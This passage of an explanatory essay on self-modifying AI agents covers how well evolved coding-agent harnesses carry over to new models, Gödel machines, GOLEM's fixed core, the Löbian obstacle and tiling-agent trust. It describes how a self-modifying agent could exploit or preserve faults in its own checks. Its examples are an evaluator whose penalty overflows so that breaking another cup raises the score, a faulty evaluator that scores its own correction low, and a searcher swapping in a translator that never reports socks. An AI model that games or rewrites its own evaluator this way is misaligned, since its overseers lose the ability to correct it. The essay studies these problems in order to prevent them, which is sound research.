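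Lin and colleagues designed the files so that each kind of failure could be traced to one type of part, and someone can add middleware without editing the prompt. But they found that the parts' effects are not additive. On the 30 hardest tasks, the starting harness scored 51.7 per cent and the finished one 53.3. Adding only the evolved long-term memory to the starting harness raised the score to above 56.7, so the other changes together lowered it by more than 3 points. That is only about one task in 30, but it illustrates that parts kept in separate files can still interact.

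### New models in old harnesses

The language model is a part too, and owners replace it whenever a better one comes out. Researchers have tested whether an evolved harness still helps after such a change. In the table, "before" is the score with the original harness and "after" is the score with the evolved one. The first row of each group shows the model used in the tests while the harness evolved.

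| Harness and test | Model | Before | After | Gain |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, 60 SWE-bench tasks | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 78.3% | 10.0 |
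| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% | 30.0 |

After each of the six replacements, the evolved harness still did better than the original one, but the size of the gain varied a great deal. On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the gain from 16.5 points to 1.3, an interaction effect of −15.2 points. The 2025 paper presents these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but that seems too strong for Polyglot. The Claude models did much better than o3-mini with the original harness, so they may not have needed most of what the evolved one provided.

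Other systems had similar results. Lin and colleagues' harness gained 5.1 to 10.1 points with models from three other families, and 7.3 with its own. When Wang and colleagues moved their best agent from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5, it solved 57 per cent of a related set of tasks, about as many as the best agent designed by people. But they did not compare it with their starting agent on GPT-5, so the result does not show how much of the gain carried over.

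An agent that receives a new model therefore has some reason to keep its current harness while it runs new tests. It should first retest expensive features, such as making several attempts at every task, because the new model may no longer need them.

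## Whether some part must judge the changes and stay fixed

Researchers did not let the coding agents that rewrote themselves change the tests or the scoring, so those agents never had to decide whether to change them. But if a household robot can rewrite any of its units, its evaluator has to score plans to install a new evaluator as well as plans to install a new planner.

Suppose the evaluator stores its total penalty in a single byte, which goes back to 0 after 255. Each broken cup adds a penalty of 64, so three cups add up to 192, but four add up to 256, which the byte records as 0. A robot that has broken three cups can therefore improve its score by breaking a fourth. A corrected evaluator would prevent that, so the faulty one gives the correction a low score, and an agent that preserves its goals also keeps the mistakes in them.

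A second evaluator could judge changes to the first, but then something has to judge changes to the second, and so on. Designers can end this regress by making one part unchangeable, or by letting the agent change any part once it has proved that the change helps. Some researchers have instead looked for conditions under which an agent would trust its later self and so have no reason to change how it decides.

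### A core that never changes

Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, proposed a fixed framework that designers could wrap around many kinds of AI system. The replaceable parts do most of the thinking, and the fixed parts decide which replacements to accept:

| Component | What it does | Replaceable? |
|--|--|--|
| Operator | Chooses the system's actions | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates what would happen if a given operator were in charge | Yes |
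| Searcher | Looks for better programs | Yes |
| Memory manager | Decides which records to keep | Yes |
| Historical repository | Stores the records | No |
| Tester | Checks predictors against the records | No |
| Goal evaluator | Scores possible futures | No |

To replace the operator, the searcher proposes candidates, the predictor estimates the future each would produce, and the goal evaluator scores those futures. To replace the predictor, the tester gives each candidate the records up to some date and compares its forecasts with what happened next. Goertzel argued informally that such a system might keep its initial goals while becoming far more intelligent, because the same evaluator would approve every new operator.

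The fixed part may stop working properly when other parts change. Suppose the robot's goal evaluator subtracts five points for every memory entry of the form "sock on floor", and a new perception unit stores a three-dimensional model of the room instead. The evaluator finds no such entries, so it deducts no points from any plan. An engineer can add a program that translates the model into the old entries, but that program then helps to determine what the robot pursues. If the searcher can replace the translator, it may find one that never reports a sock. Fixing the translator means the format of the room model must stay fixed too, which leaves less of the robot open to change.

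The tester has a similar weakness, because it can use only records of what earlier operators did. A predictor could pass every test on records of a year of slow driving and still be wrong about a faster operator.

The core of an embedded agent is also fixed only in the sense that the normal update procedure never alters it. The chip that stores it is inside the house, where an operator with a gripper could reach it. Designers could make preserving the core one of the agent's goals, but then any argument that the core will last would apply only to systems with that goal.

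An agent also cannot speed up a part of itself that must stay fixed. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, criticized Hutter's methods for this, because they search for proofs with a procedure that they cannot modify. Their running time has the best possible order of growth, but according to Schmidhuber it includes constant factors that are typically far larger than 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

### Any change that comes with a proof

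Schmidhuber's alternative, the Gödel machine, has no permanently fixed software. It starts with a program for acting in the world, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function. The description of the software can be part of the software without circularity, much as a program can print its own code. The machine then works as follows:

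1. While the first program acts, the searcher tries out proof techniques, which are programs that generate proofs.
2. A technique writes a candidate rewrite of the machine's software, called a switchprog, and builds a proof one line at a time. The only instructions for adding a line copy an axiom, apply a rule of inference or record an observed part of the machine's state, so no invalid step can get in.
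3. The search succeeds when the last line is a target theorem, which compares running the switchprog at a particular time t with leaving the software alone:

   utility if the machine switches at t > utility if it does not switch at t

4. The machine checks that t has not yet passed, waits for it, and runs the switchprog, which may rewrite everything, including the searcher.

The search divides time among techniques by probability, giving short techniques more. In round i, a technique with probability P gets 2ⁱ × P steps. A technique with probability 1/1,000 that needs a million steps therefore succeeds in round 30, because 2³⁰ ÷ 1,000 is about 1.07 million. By the end of that round, the whole search has taken at most about two billion steps.

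Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", because a machine that leaves its software alone will keep searching, and so the target theorem compares the rewrite with everything the machine might find later. Suppose the robot scores 10 a day, has 100 days left and has found a planner that would score 12 a day. Its axioms also imply that five more days of searching will turn up a planner that scores 15 a day.

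| Choice | Total score |
|--|--|
| Wait for the better planner | 5 × 10 + 95 × 15 = 1,475 |
| Install the first planner and keep searching | 5 × 12 + 95 × 15 = 1,485 |
| Install the first planner and delete the searcher | 100 × 12 = 1,200 |

The robot can prove the target theorem for the second choice, but it can't prove it for the third if its axioms are true. It avoids a short-sighted change without a separate part to check for one.

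"Optimal" here means better than waiting, given the axioms and the initial searcher. A better rewrite may exist that the machine would never find. The machine can also change its axioms, its utility function or the form of the target theorem, as long as it proves under the old versions that the new ones are better. If the best it can do is press the same lever forever, it may judge that it no longer needs the searcher and delete it, leaving no part to judge changes.

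Schmidhuber expected that limited rewrites would often be easier to justify than total ones. In his example, it is 8 pm, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. A machine can prove that it should leave now without working out the best route or what to do tomorrow. The household robot changes one part at a time for a similar reason, but Schmidhuber's machine has to prove that the postponed decisions do not matter yet.

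### Objections to the Gödel machine

Any consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic and that a program can list leaves some true statements unprovable, so a Gödel machine has to ignore any useful change whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber replied that people could not do much about such improvements either. But people often adopt a change because it did well in tests, without proving that it will help, and the Darwin Gödel Machine does the same. A Gödel machine can also treat test results as evidence, but only if its axioms determine how much a good result should raise the expected benefit of a change.

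Proofs that do exist are easier to find than they were in 2003. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in language models and program verification is a reason to reconsider systems that inspect and modify themselves, provided that every modification comes with a proof. Designers could then prove properties of the whole system even though its code changes. The proof might establish only that the robot never drives over a listed cup, which is much easier than proving that a change raises its score for the rest of its life.

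The axioms are a more serious weakness. If the hardware axioms leave out heat, the robot can prove that a new planner is harmless even though it will overheat the shared chip. Schmidhuber suggested that realistic machines should describe their own hardware with probabilities too, because all hardware makes errors. This helps with errors that the axioms allow for, but not with a cause they leave out.

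His theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, and consistent axioms can be false. For example, if arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when someone adds the false axiom that it is inconsistent. A machine with false axioms may prove that a change is optimal, make the change, and be ruined by it. The theorem protects the robot only if what the axioms imply about its future is true.

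### The Löbian obstacle

The remaining objection concerns an agent's trust in its own proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013, in work on agents that approve successors like themselves. Researchers call these tiling agents because their design repeats over time, like tiles across a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes a version in which all the successors share the same axioms, and trusting one means proving that whatever it concludes will be true.

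The agent usually cannot do this by predicting its successor's actions. If the agent could work out everything a better planner would do, it would not need the better planner. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares used the term "Vingean reflection" for reasoning about a successor in more general terms. The term refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict minds smarter than one's own.

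Let T be the robot's theory, meaning its axioms and rules of inference, and let □S mean that T proves the statement S. The robot carries out a plan only if T proves that the plan is safe. It is considering a successor that has a faster planner but the same theory and the same rule for carrying out plans.

1. The robot can prove that the successor will carry out a plan only if □(the plan is safe).
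2. To approve the successor, the robot has to prove that every plan the successor carries out is safe.
3. It does not know what those plans will be, so it cannot check them one at a time.
4. It therefore needs T to prove, for any plan, that if □(the plan is safe), then the plan is safe.
5. According to Löb's theorem, if T proves □S → S for some statement S, then T also proves S.
6. T would therefore prove that every plan is safe, including driving down the stairs.

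The Löbian obstacle is that a consistent theory containing ordinary arithmetic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. If it could, it would prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then also prove 0 = 1.

The proof of Löb's theorem starts by supposing that T proves □S → S. Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves then gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → S.

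1. If T proves L, it also proves □L → S, because the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves L, it can also verify that proof, so it proves □L.
3. Together, these give a proof of S. T can follow this argument, so it proves □L → □S.
4. By assumption, T proves □S → S, so it proves □L → S.
5. That is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore □L as well.
6. From □L and □L → S, T proves S.

The obstacle appears even in very small cases. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor considers a program that accepts another program as its successor only if it can prove the successor safe. The program cannot prove that it is safe itself, so it has to reject an exact copy. Payor makes a small change to the rule that lets the program accept the copy.

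Schmidhuber answered worries about later rewrites by saying that a proof of the target theorem already covers them. That is true of any such proof, but the machine still has to find one. If a rewrite leaves the machine acting on further proofs, the machine may have to show that acting on them will turn out well, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to showing this. Schmidhuber thought it might be easy to prove the benefit of doubling the speed of part of the searcher. But if the benefit comes from finding proofs sooner, it depends on whether the machine does well to act on those proofs. A planner that returns the same plans in half the time avoids this difficulty, because its benefit does not depend on any later proof.

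### Countdowns and procrastination

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed ways around part of the obstacle. One is to give each successor a slightly weaker theory. T₀ is ordinary arithmetic, T₁ adds that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same about T₁, and so on. A robot that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The robot that uses T₀ cannot approve any successor in this way. Starting from T₁₀₀ allows a hundred changes instead of three, but each successor can still prove less than the robot before it.

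Fallenstein found a way for every successor to use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ (kappa) for a whole number that it does not specify. If an agent using the theory knows that the theory proves a statement about κ, the agent may conclude only the same statement about κ − 1. This small weakening is enough to block Löb's argument. The method also suits some goals well. If the robot wants no cup to break in the next κ steps, a successor that takes over one step later has to protect the cups for only κ − 1 steps. The method is less natural for goals that cannot be written as a limit on what happens within some number of steps.

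A theory that trusts itself too much can also fail in a way that Yudkowsky named the procrastination paradox. Suppose the robot has to press a button at least once, on any day it likes. Pressing takes a little energy, so the robot leaves the button alone whenever it can prove that it will press it later. Suppose also that its theory did assert that everything it proves is true. On Monday, the robot can reason as follows:

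- On Tuesday, it will either press the button or have a proof that it will press it after Tuesday.
- If it has such a proof, it will press the button after Tuesday, because whatever it proves is true.
- Either way, it will press the button after Monday, so it need not press it now.

The same reasoning applies on Tuesday and every later day, so the robot never presses the button, although every day it has a proof that it will.

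The charger example in the previous section failed in much the same way. The weakening theories avoid the paradox because they run out. If each day's robot uses a weaker theory than the previous day's, the robot that uses T₀ has no successor it can rely on and has to press the button itself. Any method that gives an agent more trust in itself than this needs another way to ensure that the button gets pressed.

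### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to reasoning with probabilities. A robot can be 99 per cent sure that its successor's conclusions are correct without being committed to all of them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to replace proof with a weaker relation, trust. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. An agent tiles if it trusts its own later selves in this sense. Demski calls self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification in *Seeking Collaborators*.

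Whether an agent trusts its later self depends partly on how it makes decisions. Suppose someone who can predict the robot perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the robot for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the robot $100, but only if the robot would have paid up on heads. Before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth

½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = $45

Once the coin has landed heads, refusing saves $10, so a robot that looks only at its present situation will refuse. This gives it a reason to rewrite itself before the toss. Updateless decision theory removes that reason by having the robot do what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned how the coin landed.

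Demski and colleagues prove tiling theorems for two versions of this theory. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a response to every possible observation in a single calculation. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on what the agent effectively does and not on whether it modified itself to do it. The agent could then simply choose any behaviour that it could install by modifying itself, so it never strictly prefers the modification. They do not find this very satisfying, because the single calculation has already fixed every response and leaves no later decision to trust. No realistic agent could work out its whole future this way either.

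UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, which is more realistic but can leave the agent's choices poorly coordinated. Suppose the robot chooses between a red and a green button twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability q, it expects 5q dollars from red and 10(1 − q) dollars from green, so it chooses red whenever q is above 2/3. Such a robot would do better to rewrite itself to always choose green.

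The theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore has to assume that no such coordination problems arise. It also assumes that each modification changes the response to just one observation, and that the agent knows it will later follow its decision rule but not what it will choose. This last assumption is in the spirit of Vingean reflection. But the agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it knew the choice. Demski and colleagues admit that this is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

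*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes that assumption. If the agent's estimate can be too low by up to ε, a self-modification can look better than the best alternative by at most ε, because the other steps of the argument do not enlarge the error. Under further conditions, an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of choice learns to shrink its average error towards zero.

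This is more encouraging than Tětek and colleagues' result, in which small errors in choosing actions could grow exponentially. But an average can be close to zero even if one error in a million is disastrous, and a robot may get only one chance to replace its evaluator. Demski and colleagues make the related point that an agent cannot learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because some of the consequences are always still to come.

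Trust between agents that reason differently is even harder. *Abram Demski*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a plan to represent human scientific and philosophical progress as one learning process and AI progress as another, and to ask when either should trust the other.

### Dividing the judge

Separating the search for a proof from checking it solves part of the problem. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but a small program can check the finished proof line by line. In the Gödel machine, a badly designed searcher may waste time, but the checker still rejects any invalid proof it produces. A robot built this way could change its searcher freely and keep only the checker, the axioms and the rule for using them under close control.

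Even the checker can sometimes change. If the robot proves that a faster checker accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, it can install the faster one without first proving that everything the old one accepts is true. Löb's theorem matters when the robot wants a checker with stronger axioms, which would accept more proofs. The robot must then decide whether to believe the additional conclusions, and dividing the checker into smaller parts does not help it decide.

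Adding more evaluators does not help with this problem either. Having several vote on every change can reduce ordinary errors, but only if their errors are independent, as in Wimsatt's robustness test. Three copies of the evaluator with the one-byte penalty would all make the same mistake. The robot would also need a rule for counting votes, and something would have to approve changes to that rule.

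Demski and colleagues think it is generally implausible for a desirable property to tile in isolation. An argument that the robot will go on protecting cups may rely on how it forms beliefs, how it chooses actions and what it knows about itself, so each of these has to persist as well. They do allow the details of the hardware to be left out as long as it runs the software faithfully, which is the kind of guarantee used in assume-guarantee reasoning. Dividing the agent can therefore reduce how much has to stay the same, but the part that decides whether to change still has to.

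A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* suggested accepting this and assuming that some top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while everything below it can become very powerful, because it might then be easier to show that the system has the properties people want. This seems the better choice for the household robot, which gives up improvements to a small checker but can still improve almost everything else. The owner then has to notice when the checker no longer fits the rest of the robot, as when a new perception unit stops listing socks, and replace the checker while the robot is switched off.
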